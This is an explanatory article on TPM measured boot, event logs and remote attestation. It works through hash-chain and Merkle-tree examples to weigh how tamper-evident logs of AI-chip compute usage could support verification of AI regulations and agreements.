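# TPM measured boot and event logs as a precedent for logging the use of AI chips

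## What are a TPM, measured boot and a compute usage log?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a computer security component that holds cryptographic keys and a small set of registers, and signs statements about what the registers contain. Most business laptops and servers now on sale include one, according to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the specification. One of its uses is to support measured boot, in which the computer records each piece of software before running it during startup, so that a remote party can later check that nobody has altered the record. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence call for a similarly checkable record of how much computing an AI chip has done. No log of that kind yet meets the standard the proposals need, so two decades of experience with TPMs are a natural source of evidence on how reliable such a log would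 be.

### A small register and a large log

The whole design depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output. Changing one bit of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share an output. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint, so someone who has kept only a 32-byte hash can check whether a file of many gigabytes has changed. In measured boot, a measurement is the hash of a piece of code, data or configuration, taken before the machine uses it.

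A TPM records measurements in its platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which it typically has 24. Software cannot set a PCR to a value it chooses, but can only extend it, which replaces the current value with the hash of that value joined to the new measurement. The only other way to change a PCR is a permitted reset, such as the one that happens at restart. A PCR's value therefore depends on every measurement since the last reset and on their order, so a malicious program that was measured when it loaded cannot later remove its measurement.

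By convention, each register holds measurements of particular parts of the system. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation from the open-source PC firmware project TianoCore, assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) and PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system. The measurement of the manufacturer's own firmware goes into PCR 0, that of code from a plug-in card into PCR 2, that of the operating system's loader into PCR 4, and that of the list of signing keys the machine accepts into PCR 7. Most of the registers above 15 are used for a second kind of launch, which starts a new chain of measurements on a machine that is already running.

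After a normal start, a register holds one fingerprint of many events, and nobody can recover the events from it. The firmware and the operating system therefore keep an event log, a list of the measurements and what each stands for, in ordinary memory or storage. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how Linux and Windows systems use their TPMs, explains that the log sits outside the TPM because the TPM has too little memory for it. Any program with enough privileges can edit the log, but whoever checks it can detect the change by recomputing the register values from the logged measurements and comparing them with the values that the TPM has signed. They won't match if anyone has altered, dropped or reordered an entry. The check needs only a few dozen trusted bytes, however long the log is.

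The register shows only that the log matches what the software extended into the TPM, not that the software measured everything it should have. Lacko and Švenda point out that recomputation can verify only a log's correctness; when they wrote, there was no scalable and reliable way to check its completeness. The TPM can't check completeness itself because it is a passive device. It receives commands and returns responses, as Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* puts it, and does not search for software to measure. If firmware sends it the hash of a harmless program but runs a harmful one, the TPM will store and sign the hash of the harmless program.

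### Recording what runs, and stopping it

Measured boot differs from verified boot, which on PCs usually takes the form of a feature called Secure Boot. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, the machine checks the next component at each stage against a database of trusted signers and hashes and a second database of revoked ones, and refuses to load anything untrusted. If a component appears in both databases, revocation takes precedence. *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (Yao and Zimmer, 2021), a briefing by two Intel engineers, explains that measured boot only records the next component's digest in a trusted place, without checking or blocking the component, so that it can be judged later.

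If an attacker replaces the operating system's loader with a version that has no valid signature, verified boot stops the machine, and an administrator has to find out why. Under measured boot, the machine starts as usual with the attacker's loader in control, but the register now contains a measurement that no legitimate loader would have produced, and the attacker cannot remove it. If the loader is instead an old version with a known flaw, still properly signed and not yet revoked, verified boot lets it run, while the measured boot log shows which version ran. Many systems combine the two methods because each catches something the other misses, and the measurements in PCR 7 include whether Secure Boot was switched on.

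Both methods work as a chain. In measured boot, each component measures the next before handing over control, so the trustworthiness of each measurement depends on the component that made it, which was itself measured by an earlier one. The first code to run, called the root of trust for measurement, has nothing before it to measure it. On many PCs this root is a small block at the start of the firmware, which MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity*, an entry in a catalogue of computer defences, calls the "BIOS boot block". On some Intel machines, a separate module from Intel runs earlier still and can measure the first part of the firmware. The root usually begins by hashing its own code, but a corrupted root could extend the hash of an honest one instead. Everyone who relies on the log therefore has to take the root on trust, so designers keep it small and hard to change.

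Measured boot leaves judgement to the verifier, a remote party that later checks the record. The verifier sends the machine a nonce (a fresh random number) and receives the event log and a quote, which is a statement signed by the TPM that contains the nonce and a digest of chosen register values. The verifier compares the log with its reference values, the measurements it is prepared to accept. Engineers call this exchange remote attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a verifier adds nothing to security if nobody reads its results. The verifier must be able to grant or withhold something based on those results.

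Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for example, requires each host machine to send its boot log to an attestation service in the same cluster before the machine can access customers' data. The service checks the log against a policy. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* lists some of the checks, including whether Secure Boot is active with the right keys and whether debugging is off. A host that fails can't communicate with the rest of the fleet until staff have investigated and repaired it.

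### Where the TPM sits, and where it came from

A discrete TPM, the original kind, is a separate chip soldered to the motherboard and connected to the processor by a bus, a set of wires that carries data. A firmware TPM is a program that runs inside the processor package, in a protected mode that the operating system cannot enter. An intermediate kind has dedicated TPM circuitry in a package shared with other components. Windows uses any compatible TPM in the same way, and Microsoft takes no position on which kind a manufacturer should choose.

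The choice matters more to someone worried about tampering. A manufacturer can evaluate and certify a discrete TPM separately from the rest of the computer, but anyone who opens the case can reach the wires between it and the processor. Building the TPM into the processor removes that exposed path, and Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* claims this advantage for Pluton, the company's own integrated design. However, a firmware TPM depends on the soundness of a much more complicated chip. Lacko and Švenda cite successful attacks on both kinds, through the bus for discrete TPMs and through the power supply for firmware TPMs. TPMs inside the processor have still become common on PCs. Every processor that Windows 11 supports has an embedded TPM, according to Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021).

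Work on the TPM began under the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed in 1999 and which the Trusted Computing Group succeeded in 2003. *Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated* (Hachman, 2003) reported the release of version 1.2 of the specification at a conference in Amsterdam on 5 November 2003, with the first chips due the following year. The Trusted Computing Group's own timeline lists version 1.2 under 2004, but the news report is more reliable because it was written at the time. Version 1.2 tied measurements to SHA-1, a hash function that governments and software companies later abandoned as too weak. TPM 2.0, which the Trusted Computing Group (2014) announced in April 2014, when hundreds of millions of TPMs were already in use, allows a choice of hash functions. It became an international standard in 2015, and Microsoft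 required it in new models of Windows PC from 28 July 2016. Microsoft then made it a condition of running Windows 11, which it announced on 24 June 2021 and released that October, so the requirement also affected owners of older PCs. Version 185 of the specification, from March 2026, adds signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

### A log of how much a chip has computed

A compute usage log is a tamper-evident record of how much work an AI chip has done, and when. Tamper-evident is weaker than tamper-proof, because someone may still be able to damage or falsify the record, but not without leaving signs that a verifier can find. The quantities come from a metering source, which is a counter or sensor on or near the chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists elapsed time, arithmetic operations, power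 consumption and data transfer to memory as things to meter. An entry might give the number of operations that one chip carried out in one hour. Like measured boot, such a log blocks nothing. The counterpart of verified boot would be the licensing scheme in the same paper, under which a chip slows down or stops once it has done all the work its licence allows.

Regulators are among those who could use the log. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it places extra duties on the developer. But the developer supplies that figure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical means of checking it. Ansari also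 rates on-chip metering as plausible but still in need of research and development.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable rate for a data-centre chip of the generation Nvidia launched in 2022, would need roughly 800 years to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about a month. No single chip's log could therefore show that a developer had passed the threshold. The verifier would have to add up thousands of logs and be sure that none was missing.

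Parties to an international agreement on AI would need the same total, but often for the harder task of checking that something had not happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer proves that it trained no model above a certain size by combining the records of everything its chips did, including idle time, to leave no room for a hidden training run. A simple register of workloads kept by a data centre's operator would not be enough to prove this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that an operator could probably falsify a register with little detail, and notes that an operator could split one large job so that it passes for several small ones.

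A compute usage log also differs from a boot log in what it contains. A verifier can check a boot log against reference values because an honest machine of a given type, running given software, should produce the same measurements every time. To keep the measurements consistent, TianoCore's rules exclude from the PCRs anything that varies between boots, such as the system clock or the boot count, and anything that identifies the individual machine, such as its serial number. A compute usage log is mainly for recording times, running totals and the chip's identity, so nobody can list in advance the correct entries for a month of a chip's work.

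The biggest difference between measured boot and a compute usage log is whether the machine's owner wants the record to be true. When Microsoft attests its own Azure hosts, it owns the machines, writes the policy and acts on the result. It is guarding against intruders and against mistakes at the factory or in the data centre, so a false log would hurt Microsoft itself. The owner of a metered AI chip may instead gain from a false log, if a true one would show a training run that breaks a rule or an agreement. That owner also has physical possession of the chip and can use as much time and equipment as it likes to tamper with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that both the chip and the computer around it may be untrustworthy. But CNAS warns that makers of commercial security hardware do not typically design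 it to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device.

TPMs have some history with owners who want to deceive the verifier. Many video games use the TPM to combat cheating, and the player who owns the computer may have a reason to falsify its report. But a player who cheats risks losing an account and has a hobbyist's budget, whereas the owner of a metered chip could be a large company or a state.

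## How does a register protect a log that is kept somewhere else?

A compute usage log could be stored on the disks of the chip's owner, who could edit it freely, and a verifier would still detect the edits by recomputing the register's value from the log and comparing it with the register. The reliability of this check depends on the extend operation and the hash function it uses.

### The extend formula

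TianoCore gives the extend operation as a single formula, which in shorter notation is

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || d)

H is the hash function and d is the measurement, the hash of the event. The two bars mean the TPM joins the old value and d end to end before hashing. With SHA-256, each value is 32 bytes, so the TPM hashes 64 bytes and keeps the 32-byte result. After a reset, a register starts from a known value, usually zero, and recomputation starts from that value.

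The event itself normally stays outside the TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), which sets out what a PC's firmware must measure and log, explains that this is because the TPM is usually a separate chip, slower than the processor and connected by a slow bus. Firmware should therefore hash large pieces of code on the main processor and send the TPM as little as possible. The 2023 version was still the latest one the group listed in November 2026.

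### A toy register, worked by hand

Nobody would want to compute SHA-256 with a pencil, but a toy function shows the mechanism. Take

H(p, m) = (p² + 3m + 7) mod 97

where p is the register's old value, m is the new entry, and "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. This function is insecure and serves only as an illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, it takes the entry itself where a TPM would take the entry's hash. Suppose that the register starts at 0 and that a chip reports 12 hours of use, then 5, then 30:

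- 0² + 3 × 12 + 7 = 43, so the register goes to 43.
- 43² + 3 × 5 + 7 = 1,871, which leaves a remainder of 28.
- 28² + 3 × 30 + 7 = 881, which leaves a remainder of 8.

The verifier gets the final value, 8, from the register and the log from the owner. If the owner has edited the log, recomputing the final value from it gives a number other than 8.

| Log that the owner hands over | Values on recomputation | Final value |
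|---|---|---|
| 12, 5, 30 (the true log) | 43, 28, 8 | 8 |
| 5, 12, 30 (first two entries swapped) | 22, 42, 18 | 18 |
| 12, 30 (second entry deleted) | 43, 6 | 6 |
| 12, 4, 30 (the 5 changed to a 4) | 43, 25, 43 | 43 |
| 12, 5 (last entry dropped) | 43, 28 | 28 |

The swapped log still adds up to 47 hours, so a verifier who checked only the total would accept it. But replaying the swapped log gives a value that doesn't match the register, because each step squares the result of everything before it, so an entry's effect depends on its place in the list.

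The shortened log in the last row ends at 28, a value the register held before the chip reported its final 30 hours. A verifier who accepted an old reading of the register would accept this log. The verifier therefore needs a fresh reading, and the nonce in a signed quote shows that the reading is fresh.

An owner could forge a log under the toy function in a few minutes. Entries of 12, 1 and 12 hours take the register to 43, 16 and 8, so the owner could report 25 hours of use instead of 47 and still pass the check. The register has only 97 possible values, so even a log written at random has about one chance in 97 of matching.

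### Why a real hash function prevents this

The security of a PCR depends on the assumption that nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs for which the hash function gives the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible inputs than 32-byte outputs. Osborn and Challener (2013) make a stronger assumption that can't be literally true, saying that the hash function is "assumed to be a one-to-one function", so that each register value stands for one sequence of extends.

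If an owner has found two different lists of measurements that lead to the same final register value, then the last extend in each list hashes a 64-byte string, made of the old register value and a measurement, to that same value. If the two strings differ, the owner has found a collision. If they are identical, the lists have the same last measurement and the register held the same value before it, so the same comparison can be made for the previous extend in each list.

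Since the lists differ somewhere, this walk backwards can end in only two ways. It may reach a step where two different strings have the same hash, which is a collision. Or the shorter list may run out first, with everything in it matching the end of the longer one. An extend in the longer list would then have produced the register's starting value, so the owner would have found an input that hashes to, say, exactly 32 zero bytes. Nobody knows how to do that either. The argument depends on both halves of the string having a fixed length, because otherwise the same string could be split in two different places and represent two different histories.

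In the remaining case, the measurements all match but the events behind them differ. Two different events then have the same hash, so the owner has again found a collision.

The best known general method of finding a SHA-256 collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations. A machine that did a billion billion of them every second would need roughly ten trillion years. Rewriting an existing log is harder still, because the forger must match a value that is already in the register. Someone who can choose what goes into the log needs only a collision. They could prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash, extend the register with that hash, and decide later which version to show. Researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced such a collision for SHA-1 in 2017, with two different PDF files that had the same hash. This matters for a usage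 log because the owner of an AI chip decides what work it does and may have some influence over what the entries contain.

### A real event log

According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), one PCR could cover a whole log. TPMs have several so that a verifier can judge each stage of startup separately and a change in one stage doesn't affect the registers for the others.

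Each record in a PC's event log has five parts:

- the number of the PCR that the firmware extended;
- a code for the type of event;
- the digests, each labelled with its hash algorithm;
- the length of the event data;
- the event data, which may be a version string, a setting, or a description of where a program came from.

The record format is compact and has no field for a sequence number or the time. A very short record with both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest takes up 76 bytes, including 52 for the digests. The first record in the log instead uses an older layout that any software can read, and it lists the hash algorithms and digest lengths used in the other records.

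A record may need several digests because a TPM can hold parallel banks of PCRs. Each bank uses a single hash algorithm, so a TPM with a SHA-1 bank and a SHA-256 bank has two versions of PCR 0, two of PCR 1 and so on. The Trusted Computing Group says this is for compatibility, since one application may still require an old algorithm while another needs a stronger one. The firmware specification requires firmware to extend every measurement into every bank that has registers allocated to it. If the firmware does not support an algorithm that its TPM has switched on, it can turn off that bank, or it can send the data itself to the TPM to hash, which slows startup considerably. It must not leave the bank on and unused, because someone could then fill the untouched registers with a false history.

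strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, documentation from an open-source networking project, reproduces the log of one startup of an Intel machine running Ubuntu Linux. It contains 136 events that software extended into PCRs and three records that it did not. The table shows where the 136 went.

| PCR | What it covers | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manufacturer's firmware code | 8 |
| 1 | Manufacturer's configuration | 19 |
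| 2 | Drivers and programs from third parties | 10 |
| 3 | Configuration of those drivers and programs | 1 |
| 4 | Boot loader and attempts to start it | 6 |
| 5 | Boot loader's configuration, disk layout | 2 |
| 6 | Left to the manufacturer | 1 |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy | 9 |
| 8 | Commands that the boot loader ran | 67 |
| 9 | Files that the boot loader read | 11 |
| 14 | Owner's own lists of approved and blocked software | 2 |

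TianoCore's mnemonic for the first six registers is that even numbers are for code and odd numbers for configuration, with one pair each for the manufacturer, third parties and the operating system's startup. From PCR 8 upwards, the firmware specification lets the operating system's provider choose what to record. Here the boot loader used two of those registers to record almost everything it did, and nearly half of the log consists of single lines from the boot loader's startup script. One record holds 3,566 bytes of text for a submenu of advanced options. This text matters little to security, but an administrator who rewords it will change the final value of PCR 8.

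### Separators and records that nobody extends

Record 14 and records 43 to 49 in the strongSwan log are separators. A separator is a record with only four bytes of data, normally all zeros, that firmware extends into each of PCRs 0 to 7 to mark the end of its part of the startup. Later software can still extend those registers, but its measurements come after the separator, so it cannot pass them off as the firmware's.

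PCRs 3 and 6 received only a separator, so they end on the same value, which begins 3D458CFE. Anyone with a SHA-256 tool can check this value by applying the extend formula once. The separator is four zero bytes, and its hash begins DF3F6198. Hashing 32 zero bytes followed by that full digest gives the value in both registers.

The separator in PCR 7 comes early because it also divides two groups of records. In the log, five records of Secure Boot settings come before it, and three records of the keys or hashes used to verify particular programs come after it. TianoCore explains that the separator must go there so that a verifier can tell the machine's policy from its use of that policy.

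Firmware also has a separator for failures, with the value 1 in place of 0. If firmware cannot measure its own first stages, it must extend this value into all of PCRs 0 to 7, so that no later program can give them the values of a healthy startup for the rest of the session. The Trusted Computing Group also lets a manufacturer give the owner a switch that turns measuring off. Firmware then disables the TPM and, if the TPM is still reachable, closes off these registers with a separator. A verifier who expected a full log would notice that something was wrong, but would not learn what the machine ran while measuring was off.

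The three remaining records in the strongSwan log carry information that no software extended into a PCR. The specification describes such records as "valuable but untrusted information", and their digest fields contain only zeros, except in a few special cases. They can, for example, state the version of the log format or point the verifier to the manufacturer's reference values. Anyone who can edit the log can change them without changing the value of any PCR.

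One of the three is protected indirectly. It gives the privilege level from which the machine started its TPM, and that level, 3 on this machine, is also the starting value of PCR 0. If someone changed the 3 to a 0, a verifier would recompute PCR 0 from the wrong starting value, and the result would not match the register. A false pointer to reference values would not cause a mismatch.

### What the register leaves unprotected

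Some of an extended record is also unprotected, because the digest does not always cover the event data. For a boot loader, the digest is the hash of the program. The program itself is too large to copy into the log, so the event data only gives the disk and folder it came from and its address in memory. Someone could alter that description in the log, or the event type code, and the log would still match the registers. A careful verifier therefore identifies the program by its digest and treats the description as a hint.

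For other types of event, such as the Secure Boot settings, the digest covers the whole data field, so the verifier can check the field by hashing it. The Trusted Computing Group has moved at least one type of event into this group. In the original record for a startup setting, the digest covered only the setting's contents, not its name. Version 1.05 of the specification, from 2021, replaced that record with a type whose digest covers the name too. The strongSwan log has 14 records of the older type. The designers of a compute usage log would face the same choice. If the digest covered the number of operations but not a label such as "training" or "inference", the owner could change the label afterwards and the digest would still match.

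The order of events is secure only within a single register. The Trusted Computing Group gives an example in which the first, second and fourth of four events go into PCR 2 and the third goes into PCR 3. The third event could appear in any of four positions in the log and both registers would still match, so the group concludes that nobody can detect this kind of reordering. In the strongSwan log, the command to load the Linux kernel (in PCR 8) comes just before the kernel file (in PCR 9), but the registers do not prove that sequence. Separate registers on separate AI chips would have the same limitation. They could establish the order of each chip's work, but not whether a thousand chips had worked at the same time, as they would in a large training run, or one after another.

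A register also doesn't show when anything happened. Two extends produce the same result whether they are a millisecond or a month apart. A usage log would have to include the time in each entry before hashing it, and the verifier would then have to trust the clock that supplied the time.

A larger gap is that the log omits anything no software measured. According to the specification, some startup programs load further code that was hidden from the firmware when it measured them, and these programs must measure that code before running it. A program written to deceive presumably won't. The toy register has the same gap. If the chip worked for 40 hours and the metering source reported 30, the register's value would still be 8, and the log would match it.

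If the owner deletes the entries for 12, 5 and 30 hours, the verifier is left with the number 8 and can tell only that the chip reported something. A rule that relied on usage logs would have to treat a missing log as a failure, because otherwise an owner could hide a bad log by deleting it.

The log and the registers can also disagree on a machine that nobody has tampered with. The specification advises software that runs after the firmware to write each event to the log before extending it into a register. If a verifier's request arrives between the two steps, the log will contain one event that the register does not yet reflect. Firmware may also extend a few events after the operating system has copied the log. The Trusted Computing Group had to add a second table for these late events, because the registers would not match the copy without them.

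### Checking one entry: a chain or a tree

A log built with the extend formula is a hash chain. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so checking only part of the log is awkward. Suppose a chip adds an entry every minute for a year, or 525,600 entries, and a verifier wants to check one minute in March. The register holds only the final value, so the verifier needs all 525,600 measurements, about 17 megabytes, and must recompute the whole chain to see whether it ends in that value.

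The logger can instead arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, this takes three rounds. To check one entry, the verifier hashes it, then joins and hashes the result with its neighbour's hash, then with the hash of the neighbouring pair, and then with the hash of the other four entries. The final result should equal the root. This check takes three supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds only one more.

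The year's log has 525,600 entries, slightly more than 2¹⁹, so its tree needs 20 levels. The verifier can check the minute in March with about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

| | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Value that the verifier must trust | Final register value | Root |
| Hashes supplied to check one entry | 525,600 | About 20 |
| Data supplied | About 17 megabytes | 640 bytes |
| Cost of adding an entry | One hash | Up to about 20 hashes |

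Speed is a weaker argument for the tree than these figures suggest, because an ordinary processor core computes millions of short SHA-256 hashes a second. It can check one chip's log for a year in less than a second, and the logs of 10,000 chips in about an hour. The tree's main benefit is that it needs less data and reveals less. An owner could prove what a chip was doing in one disputed minute without handing over a measurement for every other minute of the year. Those measurements are hashes, but if an entry can take only a few values, it is easy to guess by hashing each of them. Either design would therefore need to add a random number to every entry before hashing it.

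A TPM's register cannot hold a growing tree, because software can only extend the register, short of a reset. But the logger could build a tree from each day's 1,440 entries and extend the register with only the root, which would make 365 extends a year. Checking one minute's entry would then take 11 hashes for that day's tree and 365 for the year's chain of roots. The owner could rewrite the current day's entries until the logger had extended that day's root, so a shorter batch would be safer but would take more computation.

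A tree makes it easy to show that an entry is in the log, which suits spot checks. It does not reduce the work of adding up a year's computing, because the verifier has to see all 525,600 entries whichever structure the logger uses.

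## How does a remote party check the log?

A remote verifier cannot read a PCR directly. It has to request the value through software that the machine's owner controls, and that software could report any value. The verifier therefore needs the TPM to sign the PCR values, and it needs evidence that the signature is recent and came from a real TPM.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has described the procedure in three documents. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles. The attester is the machine being checked. The verifier judges its evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's keys, and a reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier compares with the evidence. One organisation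 can hold several of these roles, as Microsoft does when it attests its own Azure hosts. For a metered AI chip, the owner would run the attester, the chipmaker would be the endorser and a regulator might be the relying party, but they would still have to agree on who runs the verifier.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) applies these roles to routers, switches and firewalls. *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024) defines the messages that the machine and the verifier exchange, and is the only one of these documents on the IETF's standards track.

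### From nonce to verdict

The verifier sends the machine a nonce and a list of PCRs to read. The machine passes both to its TPM, which reads those registers, builds a quote containing the nonce, and signs the quote. The machine then returns the quote, the signature and the event log. The verifier runs a series of checks, and if any of them fails, Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the device.

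A valid signature means that the owner's software neither invented the quote nor altered it after the TPM signed it. The TPM signs an exact string of bytes, so the machine has to pass the quote on unchanged. Even converting it to another data format without changing its content would invalidate the signature.

If the nonce in the quote is not the one the verifier sent, the machine may be replaying an old quote (a replay attack). Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues require the nonce to come from a source of randomness outside the machine. An owner who could predict Friday's nonce on Monday could collect Friday's quote on Monday, and it would cover none of the work in between. A matching nonce shows only that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce, so the verifier also sets a time limit for the reply. Together, the nonce and the time limit show that the TPM signed the quote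 between the time the verifier sent the nonce and the time it received the quote, but they don't show when the events in the log happened.

The verifier next recomputes the register values from the log. A match with the reported values rules out changed, missing or reordered entries within each register. The verifier needs every entry that went into a register, even to check just one of them. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore suggest that designers keep rare, important events in a separate register from routine ones. In a compute usage log, changes to the meter's settings could go in a different register from the hourly totals.

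Reading the entries makes sense only after this, because until then anyone could have written them. The verifier compares them with its reference values to rule out software it has not approved. A PC's manufacturer can supply these values in a signed file. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* defines the file's format.

Firmware that always runs the same steps in the same order should leave its register at one known value, so a verifier that finds that value can skip the log. An operating system starts its programs in a varying order, so its register has no single correct value and the verifier must judge each log entry. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that one opaque value for a whole system becomes unmanageable when administrators update its parts at different times.

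A verifier can err by passing a corrupted system or by failing a sound one. Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a game that the adversary wins if a corrupted system passes, and they point out that a verifier that failed every system would never lose. *Attestation Security*, from the documentation of the open-source attestation project Keylime, also counts causing a sound machine to fail as a successful attack. Under an international agreement, a false failure could look like evidence of a violation.

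### What the TPM signs

*TPM2 Quote*, a reference page for programmers, lists the fields of a TPM 2.0 quote and cites the Trusted Computing Group's library specification for them.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| magic | A fixed marker for structures that the TPM built itself |
| type | The kind of statement, in this case a quote |
| signer | The name of the key that signs |
| extraData | Data from the caller, which is where the nonce goes |
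| clockInfo | The TPM's clock, its counts of resets and restarts, and a flag that warns if the clock might repeat an earlier reading |
| firmwareVersion | The version of the TPM's own firmware |
| pcrSelect | Which registers the quote covers, and in which banks |
| pcrDigest | One hash of all those registers' values |

The quote contains a single hash of the register values, called pcrDigest, rather than the values themselves. If it covers PCRs 0 to 9, the verifier recomputes those ten values from the log, joins them and hashes the result, which should equal pcrDigest. If it doesn't, the verifier can't tell from the digest which register is wrong. Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues therefore let the machine send the individual values as well, unsigned. The verifier can check them by hashing them together and comparing the result with the signed digest. It then has to recompute only the registers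 that have changed since its last check.

With some signing keys, the TPM hides the reset count, restart count and firmware version by adding a secret number to each. TPM code in Android's source repository derives these numbers from the key's name and a secret inside the TPM, so they stay the same across quotes signed with the same key. A verifier can therefore see a count go up without knowing its true value.

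A TPM's firmware also reports its own version, so the reported version is only as reliable as that firmware. Until recently, users could only assume that a TPM was running the version they expected, according to Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025). To fix this, the group introduced a kind of key that is tied to one firmware version. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the TPM cannot use that key while running a different version, so an administrator can test the version remotely.

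### Why believe the key?

An owner could create a signing key in ordinary software and use it to sign a correctly formatted but false quote. To prevent this, each TPM has a unique endorsement key whose private half stays inside the TPM. The manufacturer usually stores a certificate for this key in the TPM's permanent memory. The certificate carries the manufacturer's signature, so a verifier that trusts the manufacturer can tell a real TPM from an imitation.

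A TPM signs quotes with an attestation key rather than its endorsement key. The endorsement key permanently identifies one TPM, so using it everywhere would let anyone who saw the quotes track the machine. The specifications also require only that the endorsement key can decrypt, not that it can sign. The attestation key is restricted, which means the TPM will not use it to sign outside data that begins with the marker in the table's first row. Without that rule, an owner could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it like any other file.

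The verifier still has to learn that the attestation key lives in the same TPM as the endorsement key. Since the endorsement key cannot simply sign a statement to that effect, the proof uses decryption, through a pair of commands that *TPM2 ActivateCredential* describes:

1. The machine sends the endorsement key's certificate and the public half of its attestation key, along with that key's properties, such as whether it is restricted.
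2. The verifier, or a service acting for it, checks the certificate. It then encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and ties the secret to a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties.
3. The TPM decrypts the secret, but releases it only if it also holds the attestation key that matches the hash.
4. The machine returns the secret, and the verifier records that the two keys belong together.

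The TPM would not release the secret if the owner had submitted a key made in software, because it would hold no matching key. If the owner had lied about the key's properties, the hash would be wrong.

Privacy matters less for network equipment, so Fedorkow and colleagues use a simpler method. The manufacturer installs two certificates at the factory, one for a key that identifies the device and one for the attestation key, and both contain the device's serial number. This would suit a metered AI chip, because a verifier can do little with a usage log without knowing which chip it covers.

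An endorsement certificate identifies a TPM, not the computer around it. Keylime notes that the TPM 2.0 specification tells users to establish which machine a TPM belongs to before they trust its quotes, but gives them no built-in way to do so. A verifier that skips this step might accept a genuine quote relayed from another machine. Fedorkow and colleagues add that if someone moves a stolen TPM into a counterfeit device, the counterfeit may become indistinguishable from the real one, and they advise owners to protect their devices physically. That advice does not help if the owner wants to cheat. Building the TPM's functions into the AI chip itself would make the swap much harder.

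The guarantee is weaker still for a virtual TPM, a program that a cloud provider runs for each rented machine. Nobody certifies virtual TPMs, so customers typically have only the provider's claim that theirs follows the specification.

### A log that keeps growing

A boot log has usually stopped growing by the time a verifier asks for it. A log of a running machine's activity keeps growing, and the machine cannot sign a quote and copy the log at the same instant.

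The toy register from the previous section held 8 after entries of 12, 5 and 30 hours. Suppose the TPM signs a quote at that point, and the chip then reports another 7 hours before the machine copies the log. The register moves to 92, since 8² + 3 × 7 + 7 = 92. The verifier's quote for 8 doesn't match the log, which leads to 92, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

The verifier can solve this by comparing the recomputed value with the quote after every entry, not just at the end. It gets 43, then 28, then 8, which matches, so the quote covers the first three entries. The fourth remains unproven until the next quote. With SHA-256, a match at any other point is practically impossible.

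This works only if the copied log includes every entry covered by the quote. If a machine copies its log before requesting the quote, the copy may lack entries added in between, and the verifier would find no match. The machine should therefore take the quote first. If its software also logs each entry before extending the register, the copy will contain every entry the quote covers.

A quote that covers several registers complicates the search, because its digest combines all their values. The verifier can again use the unsigned individual values, first confirming that they hash to the signed digest and then searching for the point in the log that matches the growing register's value alone.

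### Sending only the new entries

If the verifier has kept the value 8 and recorded that it came after entry three, it can check the next quote without starting again from zero. It asks for everything after entry three, receives the single entry of 7 hours, and needs one step to reach 92.

Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues let a verifier request log entries continuing from a chosen point, which it can identify by an entry's number, an entry's content or a time. The verifier can also limit how many entries come back. If it identifies the point by content and two entries have that content, the machine must return an error. A usage log might well contain identical entries, for example if a chip was idle for two hours in a row, so entry numbers would be safer.

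Sending only the new hashes saves a lot of data when a log runs for months. If a chip adds an entry every minute and a verifier checks the log every hour, each check needs 60 new hashes, or just under 2 kilobytes. Over a year, that adds up to about 17 megabytes per chip. Sending every hash since the start of the year at each check would add up to about 74 gigabytes.

The verifier has to store its last confirmed value safely and detect when the machine restarts, which it can do using the reset count in the quote. A restart clears the register, so no later signature will cover entries that the chip added after the last quote. A machine could take one more quote before a planned shutdown, but with hourly checks, a sudden power cut could still leave up to an hour of work unproven.

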